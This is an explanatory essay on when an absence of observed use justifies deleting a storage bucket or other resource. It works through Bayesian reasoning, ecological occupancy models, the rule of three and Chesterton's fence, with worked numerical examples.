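# Inferring that something is unneeded from a failure to observe its use

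## When failing to see a use is evidence that there is none

People who look after computer systems often delete files, servers, access permissions and old code because they have seen no sign that anyone uses them. AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by running commands or calling tools, do the same. The inference that nobody would miss these things is sometimes sound and sometimes badly wrong. Ecologists have worked on a similar problem for decades. When a survey finds no frogs in a pond, there may be none, or the survey may have missed them, and ecologists have developed statistical methods for telling these cases apart.

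Suppose a company rents a storage bucket, a container for files on a cloud provider's servers. The access log shows no reads in the past 90 days. The bucket costs a little money every month, nobody on the current team remembers setting it up, and someone proposes deleting it.

A *resource* is anything that someone might delete, such as a file, database, server, permission or piece of code. A *dependency* is a person, program or process that would fail or suffer harm if the resource were gone. A resource is *needed* if it has at least one dependency, even if that dependency doesn't use it during the period watched. The *usage record* is the log, counter or timestamp that people check for use, and the *observation window* is the period they check, here 90 days. A *non-detection* is a single look, or a whole window, in which they see no use. A *false absence*, which makes deletion dangerous,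 is a needed resource for which nobody saw any use.

### Unused and unneeded

The empty log might support any of three claims: that nobody used the bucket in those 90 days, that nobody uses it any more, or that nobody needs it. Each claim after the first needs support that the previous one did not, though people often conflate them in conversation ("it's dead, nothing touches it").

The team can conclude that nobody used the bucket during the window only if they assume that the log captures every kind of read. To conclude that nobody uses it any more, they must also assume that 90 days is long enough, since a program that opens the bucket once a year would not appear in most 90-day windows. Even if both assumptions hold, someone may still need the bucket.

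A spare key, for example, may hang unused on a neighbour's hook for ten years, but the householder would still be worse off without it, because it is there for the day the front door slams shut. Similarly, a company reads its backup copy after it has lost the original, so a long run without reads mostly means that the original is fine. A commenter in *The problem with Chesterton's fence*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, makes the same point about locks, which look less necessary the better they work because the owner never sees the thief who tried the door and went away.

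A resource can also be used without being needed. A virus scanner may open every file in the bucket every night, but it would still work if the bucket disappeared. How strongly reads indicate need therefore depends on the resource.

### What makes silence evidence

Seeing no use of a resource is evidence that it is unneeded only if that result is more likely when the resource is unneeded than when it is needed. For the bucket, that means estimating how likely an empty 90-day log was if something depends on the bucket, and how likely it was if nothing does. Statisticians call these chances likelihoods, and their ratio measures how strong the evidence is. The chance that a needed resource shows no use in the whole window is the *miss probability*, and it is usually the harder one to estimate.

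If a needed bucket of this type would go unread for 90 days only one time in a hundred, while an unneeded one nearly always would, an empty log is about a hundred times as likely if the bucket is unneeded. If the bucket is a backup, the log would probably be empty whether or not the bucket is needed. The ratio is then close to one, so the empty log is almost no evidence, and watching for another two years would not help much. Where a scanner reads every bucket every night, an empty log is surprising either way, and the first thing to suspect is that the logging is broken.

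The chance that the bucket is needed depends on both the ratio and how plausible the need was before anyone checked the log. Bayes' theorem combines the two. A hundred-to-one ratio may be enough to conclude that a bucket called "test-delete-me" is unneeded, but not enough for one called "payroll-archive".

The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is false as a general rule. Suppose the team's only worry is that the company's website uses the bucket. The site gets a thousand visits an hour, and if it used the bucket, every visit would produce a logged read. Ninety days without a read would all but rule out that the site uses it. But if an engineer looked at only ten minutes of the log on a Sunday afternoon, finding no reads would be almost no evidence that the bucket is unused, because programs that run only on weekdays wouldn't have produced any reads then either. "We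 have no evidence that anyone uses it" would be accurate in both cases, but the saying is good advice only in the second.

The essay collection Read the Sequences argues that if seeing a sign would be evidence for a hypothesis, not seeing it must be evidence against it. The probability someone assigns to a hypothesis now is a weighted average of the probabilities they would assign after seeing the sign and after not seeing it. So if a read would raise the team's estimate that the bucket is needed, the lack of a read must lower it, though perhaps only slightly.

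So if seeing something would be evidence for a conclusion, failing to see it cannot also be evidence for that conclusion. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, told a congressional hearing that the lack of subversive activity on the west coast was the most ominous sign, because it convinced him that sabotage was coming. Actual sabotage would presumably also have convinced him that more was coming. Similarly, the owner of a storage bucket may say that an empty access log is compatible with the bucket being an emergency copy. But an owner who would have cited reads as proof that the bucket matters cannot also cite the lack of reads as proof that it does.

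Fossils are the clearest example of how weak the evidence from a failed search can be. They are the central example in the philosopher Elliott Sober's paper *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), which considers whether failing to find a fossil intermediate between two species counts against their having a common ancestor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intermediate form certainly existed if the species share an ancestor and had a one-in-ten chance of existing if they do not, and that searchers have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a fossil of any form that did exist. Finding one then favours common ancestry by ten to one. Finding none is almost equally likely either way, with a probability of 99.9 per cent if the species share an ancestor and 99.99 per cent if they do not. A log that shows no use can be similarly weak evidence. A single read by the payroll program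 would establish a use, but a day without any reads is barely evidence that there is none.

The philosopher Matthew Brewer argues in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* that this approach misses something about how scientists work. He points out that researchers who study the deep past do treat missing evidence as evidence of absence, although they seldom had much expectation of finding any. On his alternative, the "Pragmatic View", this inference is warranted because it gives researchers a framework for investigating related hypotheses. A log that shows no use of a bucket is often useful in a similar way, because it gives the team a reason to ask who set the bucket up. But a reason to investigate falls well short of justifying deletion, since researchers can easily drop a hypothesis about ancient rocks later, while a deleted bucket may be unrecoverable.

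### The argument from ignorance

Logic textbooks classify "nobody has shown that it is so, therefore it is not so" as a fallacy, called *argumentum ad ignorantiam*. The name comes from John Locke, who meant something narrower. In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding*, Locke (1690) listed four ways people win assent in an argument, or at least silence the other side. One is to demand that an opponent either accept the proof offered or produce a better one. Locke objected that this proves nothing about the matter itself, since another man is not in the right just "because I know not a better".

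People in large organisations often get emails saying that a storage bucket will be deleted unless someone gives a reason to keep it by Friday. *Argument From Ignorance*, an entry from the French research laboratory ICAR, sets Locke's view of such arguments beside a softer one from Leibniz, who held that they are valid in cases of presumption, where it is reasonable to keep an opinion until someone proves the contrary. The question then becomes who carries the burden of proof. Criminal courts put it on the prosecution, and the precautionary principle puts it on whoever wants to introduce a product that might be harmful. For a storage bucket, the answer depends on how bad it would be to delete something needed or keep something unneeded, which logic alone can't settle.

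The same test applies when nobody replies to the email. The lack of replies is strong evidence that the bucket is unneeded only if someone who depends on it would probably have read the message, recognised the bucket's name, and answered before Friday. People often do not know which buckets their own programs use, and in that case the lack of replies is weak evidence, however many people received the email.

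Later writers extended Locke's term to cover inferences from missing evidence generally, and many of those inferences are good. Walton (1995), in *Arguments from Ignorance*, collects everyday conversations in which people use the argument properly, alongside notorious abuses such as the Salem witchcraft trials. He accepts, for example, the argument that the chemical quintozene is not harmful to human beings because nobody has proved that it is. He finds this reasonable because scientists had run experiments, so the conclusion rests on what they learned as well as on what they failed to find.

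The book chapter *Arguing from Ignorance* names two conditions that make such reasoning rational, an extensive search and a "closed world assumption". The second term comes from logic, where it means assuming that a proof would have been found if one existed. For the bucket, the search covers the 90 days, and the closed world assumption is that any use would appear in the log. More of one does not make up for a lack of the other. If the log omits some kinds of read, even ten years of entries would not show them.

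People can check the closed-world part to some extent. Mazor (2025), in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, describes a shopper looking for a durian, a strong-smelling fruit. The shopper smells nothing and concludes that the shop has none, then wonders whether something is wrong with their nose and sniffs a mandarin. Smelling the mandarin shows that the shopper's nose works, so the shopper can now trust the absence of a durian smell. An engineer can do the same by reading one file from the bucket and checking that the read appears in the log. If it does not, the 90 days of logs are no evidence that the bucket is unused. If it does, the engineer knows that the log records that kind of read by that route, but it may still miss reads by other routes.

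Mazor adds that the more precisely we know what to expect, the more confident we can be that something is absent. A shopper who knows which shelf the durians go on can be surer that there are none than one who has to scan the whole shop. Likewise, "no reads by the billing job, which runs at two every morning" is a far stronger finding than "no reads", although it rules out only the billing job.

### From "I see none" to "there is none"

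Philosophers of religion have examined this step closely. In 1979 William Rowe argued that some suffering, such as that of a fawn dying in a forest fire, serves no good that anyone can see and so probably serves none, which counts against the existence of a good and all-powerful God. Wykstra (1984), in *The humean obstacle to evidential arguments from suffering*, replied that a person may move from "I see none" to "it appears that there is none" only if it is reasonable for that person to believe that, if there were one, the situation would probably look different in some way they could notice. Wykstra called this the Condition of Reasonable Epistemic Access, or CORNEA, and argued that Rowe's inference fails it because people have no reason to expect to grasp such a God's purposes. Rowe's step is now called a "noseeum inference". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical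 Theism*, the name comes from bugs in the American Midwest that are so small that campers never seem to find them in a tent, even when they know the bugs are there.

CORNEA doesn't depend on theology, so it also applies to the bucket. An engineer who has found no user may say "it appears to have none" only if they have some reason to think that a user would have left a trace and that they would have recognised it. An engineer who mistakes an account named "svc-0417" for a scanner will miss a real user, even if the log is full of that account's reads.

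Justin McBrayer objected that the condition is too strict, because good inductive evidence often fails to meet it. A tenant who drops a bag down a rubbish chute has good reason to think it reached the basement, even though the tenant would have seen and heard nothing different if it had snagged. Wykstra and Perrine's *Foundations of skeptical theism* defends CORNEA against McBrayer's chief counterexample, partly by separating it from a deeper principle, CORE. Perrine's *On An Epistemic Cornerstone of Skeptical Theism* later defends a version of CORNEA against further critics.

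The dispute is unresolved, but it matters much less for deletions once the sources of evidence are kept separate. A company that has deleted a thousand unread buckets without a complaint has some reason to think the next one is safe too, even if a needed bucket would have looked exactly the same. That reason comes from the track record, so it belongs in the estimate of need made before anyone opens this bucket's log, while CORNEA applies to what the log can add to that estimate.

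### Chesterton's fence

Everything so far concerns signs of use, but the English writer G. K. Chesterton proposed looking at origins. In *Taking a Fence Down*, the Society of G.K. Chesterton traces the idea to his book *The Thing* (1929), and the current slogan, about never taking a fence down until you know why it was put up, to a 1945 notebook of John F. Kennedy's. In Chesterton's version, a reformer finds a fence across a road and says, "I don't see the use of this; let us clear it away." A more intelligent reformer refuses and tells him to go away and think. Once he can come back and say that he does see the use of it, he may get permission to destroy it.

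Chesterton argued this because the fence "did not grow there". Someone went to the trouble of building it for a reason, so a passer-by who cannot imagine the reason has probably overlooked something. He accepted that some fences should go. In the longer passage that Muehlenberg (2022) reprints in *On Chesterton's Fence*, he allows that a person who knows how a thing arose may be able to say that its purposes were bad, or that they "are no longer served".

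For the bucket this is excellent advice, because the reason for creating it is evidence that doesn't depend on the usage record. A note showing that someone made the bucket to hold files during a migration that ended in March is better evidence than another 90 days with no recorded use. For a resource kept like a spare key, the original reason may be the only useful evidence. However, the reason for keeping something can change. One participant in the LessWrong discussion distinguishes knowing why the builder built the fence from knowing why people have let it stand. Even if the migration is over, another team may have started keeping its invoices in the bucket.

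The most serious complaint against Chesterton's rule is that reasons get lost. Suppose somebody, now dead, once painted a road pink. Nobody now knows why, and the paint still costs money to maintain. Read literally, the rule would protect the pink road for ever, along with every storage bucket whose creator has left the company. *The problem with Chesterton's fence* goes further and applies the rule to itself. It argues that modern societies have an established practice of taking down fences, with a decent record, so nobody should interfere with that practice without fully understanding it. Its evidence is informal, and its main example is Britain's National Health Service. Others reply that people argued for years over reforms like that one, and that defenders of the old arrangements explained at length what those arrangements were for. The record of such thoroughly debated reforms is weak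 evidence about what happens when people remove things in ignorance.

A better argument for boldness in the same discussion is that useful fences tend to have more defenders than useless ones, so the fences that are easy to take down are, on average, the ones that should go. This works as long as the people who benefit from a fence know that they do. If a program reads a bucket once a year, the program's owner may not object to deleting the bucket because they may never have heard of it.

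Chesterton's rule still imposes a duty to inquire. Econlib's *Misusing Chesterton's Fence* calls the rule a good heuristic but denies that it creates a presumption in favour of whatever exists. On that reading, a team that has looked for the bucket's purpose and found none may weigh the cost of keeping it against the risk of losing it. How much the failed inquiry counts for depends on how likely it was to succeed. If the company has kept a request form for every bucket since it opened its cloud account, the lack of a form for this one is informative. If the only person who ever knew the purpose left three years ago and the wiki was lost with the old office server, the team has learned almost nothing by asking.

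## From repeated non-detections to a probability

An engineer needs two estimates to calculate how likely it is that a resource with an empty log is still needed. The *prior probability of need* is the chance that the resource is needed, judged before looking at its usage record. The *detection probability*, p, is the chance of seeing a needed resource in use in one look. Together they give the *remaining probability of need*, the chance that the resource is needed given that nobody saw it used. Ecologists do the same calculation for animals they fail to find in surveys.

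### The formula

Wintle, Walshe and colleagues (2012) work through the calculation with whole numbers in *Designing occupancy surveys and interpreting non-detection when observations are imperfect*. In their example, a certain animal lives at 250 of 1,000 sites. Surveyors visit every site six times, and on each visit to an occupied site they have a 50% chance of finding the animal. The probability that they miss it on all six visits to an occupied site is 0.5^6, or about 0.016, so about 4 of the 250 occupied sites produce no sightings. The 750 empty sites produce none either. The animal therefore lives at about 4 of the 754 sites without sightings, which gives a probability of about 0.005 that it lives at any given one of them.

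If the animal instead lives at three sites in four, surveyors miss it at about 12 of the 750 occupied sites, and the other 250 sites are empty. The chance that it lives at a site where it was never detected rises to 12 in 262, or 0.046 (0.045 without rounding to whole sites). That is almost nine times the earlier chance, with the same survey effort and the same result.

The same counting works for storage buckets and log checks. A bucket is needed and shows no use in n looks with probability prior × (1 − p)^n. It is unneeded with probability 1 − prior, and then it shows no use anyway. The remaining probability of need is the share of silent buckets that are needed:

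remaining probability = prior × (1 − p)^n / (prior × (1 − p)^n + 1 − prior)

The term (1 − p)^n is the miss probability. The arithmetic is easier in odds, which are the chance that the bucket is needed divided by the chance that it is not. This is because each blank look multiplies the odds by 1 − p. In the first example, the odds start at 1 to 3, and six halvings bring them to 1 to 192.

To find how many looks it needs, a team chooses the odds it is willing to accept and works backwards:

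n = (ln(target odds) − ln(prior odds)) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

Consider a bucket that has a 50 per cent chance of being needed, where each check has a 50 per cent chance of detecting use if it is needed. After seven checks that detect no use, the probability that the bucket is needed is below 1 per cent. If each check has only a 10 per cent chance of detecting use, it takes 44 checks to get below 1 per cent.

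Both formulas assume that an unneeded bucket never appears to be in use, so the team first has to filter out activity like nightly virus scans. The formulas also assume that the looks are independent. Wintle and colleagues warn that the simple count is no longer valid if detections on nearby dates tend to occur together. If the only program that reads a bucket is switched off for a month, thirty blank days provide little more evidence than one, and rereading the same log adds none.

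### The inverse fallacy

Suppose a needed database would show no connections for 90 days only one time in a hundred. If 95 per cent of the databases on a server are needed, one that shows no connections for 90 days still has about a 16 per cent chance of being needed. An engineer who reports being 99 per cent sure that nobody needs it has confused the miss probability, which is the chance of seeing no connections if the database is needed, with the chance that the database is needed if there are no connections.

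Wintle and colleagues call this mistake the inverse fallacy and cite several published surveys as examples. In one of them, *Monitoring distributions using call surveys* (2005), Pellet and Schmidt listened for four species of frog and toad at 27 ponds in western Switzerland. They calculated how many silent visits it takes to be "95% certain that a species is absent" by setting the probability of never hearing a species that is present to 0.05, without using a prior probability of presence. The result was six visits for the natterjack toad, four for the midwife toad and three for the tree frog.

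The study's own estimates of how many ponds each species occupied can serve as priors to show how much harm the mistake did. After the recommended visits, the remaining probability of presence is about 3 per cent for the natterjack toad, 0.5 per cent for the midwife toad and 4 per cent for the tree frog, so all three conclusions still hold. The natterjack occupied about half the ponds, so its miss probability and remaining probability are almost the same, which is probably one reason the mistake goes unnoticed. The mistake makes deletion look safer than it is when the prior is well above one half, and more dangerous than it is when the prior is well below one half.

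Training doesn't reliably prevent people from confusing the probability of the data given a hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the data. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to professional statisticians, and found misunderstandings in every group. A common one was treating a p-value as the chance that a hypothesis is true, when it is the chance of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the hypothesis is true. According to *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Villejoubert and Mandel found the same confusion in an experiment. The probabilities people gave for a hypothesis and its opposite often failed to add up to one, in the pattern that would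 result if they were reporting the probability of the data given each hypothesis.

The miss probability still has a proper use. Cruickshank (2017) accepts the criticism in *Inferring the absence of rare and common species from detection data*, a dissertation chapter whose co-authors include Schmidt, but points out that the miss probability can be read as the proportion of occupied sites that a survey rule would give up to developers. If a company deletes every bucket unread for 90 days, the miss probability is the share of needed buckets it will lose. The remaining probability that an unread bucket is needed is the share of its deletions that will be mistakes.

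The probability of missing a needed bucket can be very different from the share of deletions that are mistakes. If the company has 1,000 buckets, deletes those it never sees used, and has a 5 per cent chance of missing each needed one, it loses 5 per cent of the needed buckets however many there are. If 100 are needed, it deletes 905 buckets, 5 of them by mistake. If 900 are needed, it deletes 145, and 45 of those deletions, nearly a third, are mistakes.

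### Frogs, snakes, owls and gliders

Wintle and colleagues applied their formula to the cascade tree frog, which breeds in forest streams in eastern Australia. They used data from 64 sites surveyed between 1995 and 1999, either by searching at night or by leaving a tape recorder to pick up calls. At an occupied site, a night search detected the frog with probability 0.56, and a recording with probability 0.35. The frog was more likely to live on large streams, especially those with palms. At the sites where it was most likely to live, surveyors would need about 9 night searches or 18 recordings without a detection to be 95 per cent sure that it was absent.

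Those figures correspond to a prior of about 0.99, meaning the frog was almost certainly there before anyone looked. With a prior of 0.9, the formula gives 7 searches or 12 recordings. On the smallest streams without palms, where the prior was about 0.1, one blank search is enough. Apart from rounding, one blank search provides as much evidence as about 1.9 blank recordings, whatever the prior. A team that can check either a detailed access log or a cruder daily counter can likewise compare the two before agreeing on a prior.

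The chance of detecting a species also depends on the size of its population. *Inferring the absence of a species* (Kéry 2002) reports 645 visits to 87 sites over five years in search of three European snake species. The chance of seeing a smooth snake on one visit was 0.56 where the population was large and 0.09 where it was small. For the asp viper it was 0.70 and 0.23, and for the grass snake 0.25 and 0.11. Since the size of an undetected population is unknown, Kéry recommended assuming it is small. On that assumption, a site needs 34 visits without a sighting for the smooth snake, 12 for the asp viper and 26 for the grass snake before concluding that the species is absent.

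These counts set the miss probability to 5 per cent and leave out the prior, so they are not quite the number of visits after which a site is unoccupied with 95 per cent probability, which is how Kéry interpreted them. But the advice to assume a small population also applies well to deletions. The dependencies that engineers already know about are mostly used often, so a detection probability estimated from them will be too high for a script that one person runs occasionally.

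Cruickshank restored the prior to the calculation for twelve Swiss reptile species. The number of blank visits needed fell from 18 to 4 for the scarce, hard-to-see Aesculapian snake, and rose from 8 to 9 for the slow worm, which is widespread but also fairly hard to see. Cruickshank concluded that the choice of formula may not matter much in practice, because for many species the results differ by only a visit or two, and for others both numbers exceed any survey's budget. The budget argument is weaker for a storage bucket, since checking a log costs much less than a day in the field.

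Detection was also uneven in another Australian survey. *Estimating and Dealing with Detectability in Occupancy Surveys for Forest Owls* (Wintle, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2005) reports on eight visits to each of 50 places to look for two species of owl and four of tree-dwelling marsupial. Where powerful owls were resident, surveyors failed to detect them on 87 per cent of visits. For the sugar glider, a small gliding possum, the figure was 45 per cent. The researchers predicted that a 90 per cent chance of detecting resident animals would require about 18 visits for the owls and about 5 for the gliders.

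The simple formula gives 17 visits for the owl and 3 for the gliders. Rounding in the 87 per cent could explain the extra owl visit, but not the two extra glider visits. A plausible explanation is that gliders were harder to detect at some sites than at others, since the survey found that habitat quality, as well as temperature and rainfall, affected the detection of most species. Suppose, with invented numbers, that surveyors miss gliders on 20 per cent of visits at half the occupied sites and on 70 per cent at the other half. The average is still 45 per cent. But after three visits they have missed the gliders at nearly 18 per cent of occupied sites, almost all of them hard ones, and it takes five visits to get below 10 per cent.

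Needed buckets are at least as varied as glider sites. Suppose that 80 per cent of needed buckets each have a 5 per cent chance of showing no reads in 90 days, and the other 20 per cent are emergency copies that nobody reads. The miss probability is 24 per cent after 90 days and still 20 per cent after another 90, and waiting longer will not reduce it noticeably. A single average detection probability would hide this, because the miss probability calculated from it would shrink towards zero with every further look. The next section covers occupancy models, which are used to estimate detection from data.

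### Continuous records and the rule of three

An access log is continuous, so the team could divide 90 days into 90 daily looks or 2,160 hourly ones, as long as it lowers the detection probability of each look to match. Making the looks ever shorter leads to a simpler formula. If use happens at random times, at a constant average rate r, the probability of no use in a window of length W is e^(−rW), where rW is the expected number of uses in the window.

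Moore, McCarthy and colleagues (2014), in *The Optimal Number of Surveys when Detectability Varies*, apply this formula to field searches and let the rate vary unpredictably between visits. If the rate were constant, surveyors should make one long visit to save travel time. When it varies, several shorter visits give them a better chance of searching on at least one day when the rate is high. For the same reason, a team that can search only nine days of a very large log should spread those days over the quarter rather than search nine in a row.

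For a bucket with an empty 90-day log, the formula gives the following results.

| Average gap between uses | Uses expected in 90 days | Miss probability | Remaining probability, prior 10% | Remaining probability, prior 50% | Remaining probability, prior 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 12.9 | 0.0003% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 30 days | 3 | 5% | 0.6% | 5% | 31% |
| 90 days | 1 | 37% | 4% | 27% | 77% |
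| 365 days | 0.25 | 78% | 8% | 44% | 88% |

The team may not know the rate, but it can still work out which rates are implausible given that nothing was observed. Surgeons have a rule of thumb for this, the "rule of three", which Eypasch (1995) explains in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* and which the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand had set out in 1983. If none of n patients suffered a complication, the 95 per cent upper limit on its risk is about 3/n. The rule comes from solving (1 − risk)^n = 0.05, and it works well for n above 30. Eypasch applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper limits ranged from 0.4 to 12 per cent, so the smaller series provided very little evidence of safety.

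For a continuous record of length W, the upper limit on the rate of use is 3/W, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. Ninety days with no recorded use put that limit at about one use every 30 days. This barely excludes monthly use at random times, and it doesn't exclude use every two months, which would leave a 90-day log empty 22 per cent of the time. Excluding yearly use by the same standard takes three years with no recorded use. Jobs that run on a fixed schedule need a different calculation, which a later section covers.

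The limit means that a bucket used more often than once in 30 days would go 90 days without use less than one time in twenty. It is easy to commit the inverse fallacy again and read this as a 95 per cent probability that the true rate is below one use in 30 days. The limit is also not a best guess. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, describe it as a worst case and suggest 2/(5n) when people want a single estimate to compare with other risks. With each day as one trial, that would be about one day of use in 225.

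Using the upper limit as a cautious guess at the rate is misleading, because the formula then gives a miss probability of e^(−3), or 5 per cent, for any window. Ninety days without observed use give an upper limit of one use every 30 days, and nine days give one use every three days, but the miss probability is the same in both cases. The dangerous dependencies are the ones that are rarely used, so a cautious estimate should assume a low rate.

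*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a similar problem. A co-author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was under 2 per cent if the test's false-positive rate was taken from the rule of three, and about 5 per cent if it was taken from the paper's best estimate. The rule of three's higher false-positive rate looked conservative, but it made the disorder seem less likely.

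### Where the prior comes from

Wintle and colleagues prefer to take the prior from earlier surveys, though they also allow a habitat model or an expert's judgement. They advise against using 0.5 just because it seems neutral. If a species occupies 10 per cent of sites and each visit detects it, when present, with probability 0.3, it takes seven visits without a detection to be 99 per cent sure of its absence. Starting from 0.5 takes 13, and the money for the six extra visits could have gone on other sites. With resources, the risk is often deleting too soon, because far more than half of those on a production system may be needed, and a prior of 0.5 is then too low.

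For the bucket, the company's last clean-up is the closest equivalent to an earlier survey. If the team investigated 200 buckets last year and 30 turned out to be needed, 15 per cent is a reasonable starting probability that this one is needed. The team can adjust that figure up or down based on the bucket's name and any record of why someone created it, but not based on the empty log, which the formula already takes into account.

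The comparison group can be hard to choose, and the choice affects the result. Cruickshank measured how common the smooth snake is by dividing Switzerland into squares and calculating the share in which it had been seen. That share was 5 per cent with squares one kilometre across, 36 per cent with five-kilometre squares and 60 per cent with ten-kilometre squares. The number of blank visits needed to bring the chance of presence below 5 per cent rose from none to 12 to 17. Cruickshank argues that for most species there is no natural scale to prefer. A storage bucket poses the same problem, because it can be grouped with all the company's buckets, with those in the finance account, or with only the finance buckets whose creator has left. A team should probably use the narrowest group with enough investigated members to give a reliable share, then check whether a wider group would change the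 decision.

Cruickshank worries about the "none" in that series. When the prior is already below the team's target, the formula gives a negative number of looks, which ecologists treat as zero. A company that followed this literally and accepted a 5 per cent risk could delete every bucket of a type that is needed 4 per cent of the time without checking any logs. For similar cases, such as confirming that an invasive species has gone, Cruickshank suggests setting a much stricter target. How strict it should be depends on the consequences of a mistake.

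Winkler and colleagues argue that the rule of three, which people who distrust priors may prefer because it seems not to use one, throws away useful information. In their example, doctors know that an old contrast agent, a substance given to patients before X-rays, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. They try a new agent on 167 patients and see no reactions. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new agent's risk at 1.8 per cent, more than ten times the old agent's risk. With a prior centred on the old agent's record, the limit is 0.11 per cent. Priors meant to express ignorance don't settle the matter either, because statisticians use several that give different results. After ten uneventful trials, the upper limit can be anywhere from almost zero to 24 per cent.

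How much a disagreement over the prior matters depends on how often a needed resource would show use. Moving from a prior of 10 per cent to one of 90 per cent multiplies the odds of need by 81. To cancel that, the team must keep watching for about 4.4 times the average gap between uses without seeing any use. If anyone who needed the bucket would read it about once a day, at random times, two colleagues with those priors will agree within a week. If the reads would come about once a year, they need more than four extra years without a read, and the team will have made its decision based on the prior long before then.

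## Occupancy models and how they estimate missed use

Ecologists use a statistical model called the *occupancy model* to estimate both how many sites are occupied and how often observers miss an occupied one. The model uses repeated looks at many sites and doesn't need a list of the occupied ones. An engineer measuring how often a weekly check misses buckets that are in use also lacks such a list, because the check was supposed to produce it.

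MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002) set out the standard occupancy model in *Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one*. If observers hear toads at a pond on some visits but not others, and toads don't come and go during the survey, then each visit when nobody heard toads missed ones that were there. Ecologists can use such ponds to estimate how often a visit misses toads, then apply that rate to the ponds where nobody heard any.

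The data came from volunteers who listened for three minutes after sundown at 29 wetlands in Maryland, visiting each about nine times on average. They heard American toads at 10 wetlands, or 34 per cent. The model estimated that toads lived at 49 per cent, so there were probably about four wetlands where toads lived but nobody heard them. The volunteers heard spring peepers, which are louder, at 83 per cent of the wetlands, and the model estimated 85 per cent.

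### The likelihood, term by term

The simplest model has two unknowns, the detection probability p and the probability ψ (psi) that a site is occupied. For a fleet of buckets, ψ is the share in use. Fitting the model means finding the values of p and ψ that make the observed record most probable.

Suppose an engineer checks a bucket in five different weeks and finds reads only in the second and fourth. With 1 for a week with reads and 0 for a week without, its history is 01010, and the probability of that history is

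ψ × (1 − p) × p × (1 − p) × p × (1 − p)

ψ is the chance that the bucket is in use. Each p stands for a week in which the check revealed the use, and each 1 − p stands for a week in which it didn't. The expression has no term for an unused bucket because the model assumes that an unused bucket never shows reads.

A bucket with the history 00000 has the probability

ψ × (1 − p)^5 + (1 − ψ)

The first part is the chance that the bucket is in use but all five checks missed it. The second is the chance that it isn't in use, in which case five blank weeks are certain. We add the two parts because either case could have produced the record. MacKenzie and colleagues also let p differ between visits, so each week can have its own value. Multiplying the probabilities for all the buckets gives the likelihood for the whole fleet.

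If nobody looked on some occasion, the model omits the factor for that occasion. This mattered in Maryland, where volunteers visited at most a handful of wetlands on any one day and about 90 per cent of the possible observations were missing. A week in which someone had switched off access logging should be omitted too, because entering it as a 0 would count a gap in the record as a failed search.

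### A hundred buckets and two weeks

Suppose the company checks 100 buckets for reads in two separate weeks. It finds reads in both weeks for 18 buckets, in only one week for 24, and in neither for 58. The model gives these outcomes the following probabilities:

- reads in both weeks: ψp²
- reads in exactly one week: 2ψp(1 − p)
- reads in neither week: ψ(1 − p)² + (1 − ψ)

Dividing the first by the second removes ψ and leaves p / (2(1 − p)) = 18/24, so p = 0.6. Since ψp² = 0.18, ψ = 0.18/0.36 = 0.5. A rougher way to get p is to split the 24 buckets evenly between the weeks. Each week's check then found 30 buckets, 18 of which were also found in the other week, so p = 18/30 = 0.6.

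So about 50 buckets are in use. Two checks miss such a bucket with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so about 8 of the 50 are among the 58 silent ones. The chance that a given silent bucket is in use is 8/58, or 0.14. Bayes' formula gives the same answer with a prior of 0.5, but here the prior and the detection probability both come from the log. *Two-stage approaches to the analysis of occupancy data I* (Karavarsamis and Huggins, 2018) gives explicit formulas for this simple case.

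The 0.14 is much less certain than it looks, because p is estimated from only the 42 buckets with reads. Of these, 43 per cent had reads in both weeks, a figure with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 15 percentage points. That range puts the number of silent buckets in use between 3 and 20, and the chance that any given silent bucket is in use between 6 and 34 per cent.

MacKenzie and colleagues tested their method on simulated surveys. It estimated occupancy reasonably well when p was at least 0.3 with five or more visits, or at least 0.5 with two visits. They advise particular caution about estimates of ψ close to 1 when p is below 0.15 and there were fewer than seven visits, because it is then hard to tell an empty site from an occupied one that everybody missed.

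The model counts unread emergency copies as unused, so 0.14 is the chance that a silent bucket is in ordinary use. The chance that the bucket is needed is higher if the fleet contains any emergency copies.

### Age, owner and type

Some differences between buckets, such as who owns them, are easy to record. Suppose 60 of the 100 buckets belong to test accounts and 40 to the finance department. The team can fit the model to each group separately.

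| Buckets | Reads in both weeks | Reads in one week | Reads in neither | p | Share in use | Silent buckets in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 test buckets | 9 | 6 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 1 of 45 (2%) |
| 40 finance buckets | 9 | 18 | 13 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 9 of 13 (69%) |
| All 100 together | 18 | 24 | 58 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 8 of 58 (14%) |

The overall figure of 14 per cent is not accurate for either group. Deleting the test buckets with no observed use would probably destroy one that is in use, while deleting the finance buckets with no observed use would destroy about nine.

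A team that also wanted to split by age and owner would soon have only two or three buckets in each group. MacKenzie and colleagues instead use logistic regression, which writes the logarithm of the odds as a sum:

log(ψ / (1 − ψ)) = a + b × age + c × (1 if the owner has left) + d × (1 if finance)

If c were −0.7, an owner's departure would halve the odds that a bucket is in use, other things being equal. A similar sum gives p. The characteristics in these sums are called covariates.

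Covariates that change from week to week, such as whether a week includes the end of the month, can affect p but not ψ, because the model treats a bucket's status as fixed. The team must also be able to measure these covariates every week, whether or not it saw any use. It could use the job scheduler's record of when the billing program ran, but not the size of the files downloaded that week, which it knows only when the log shows a download.

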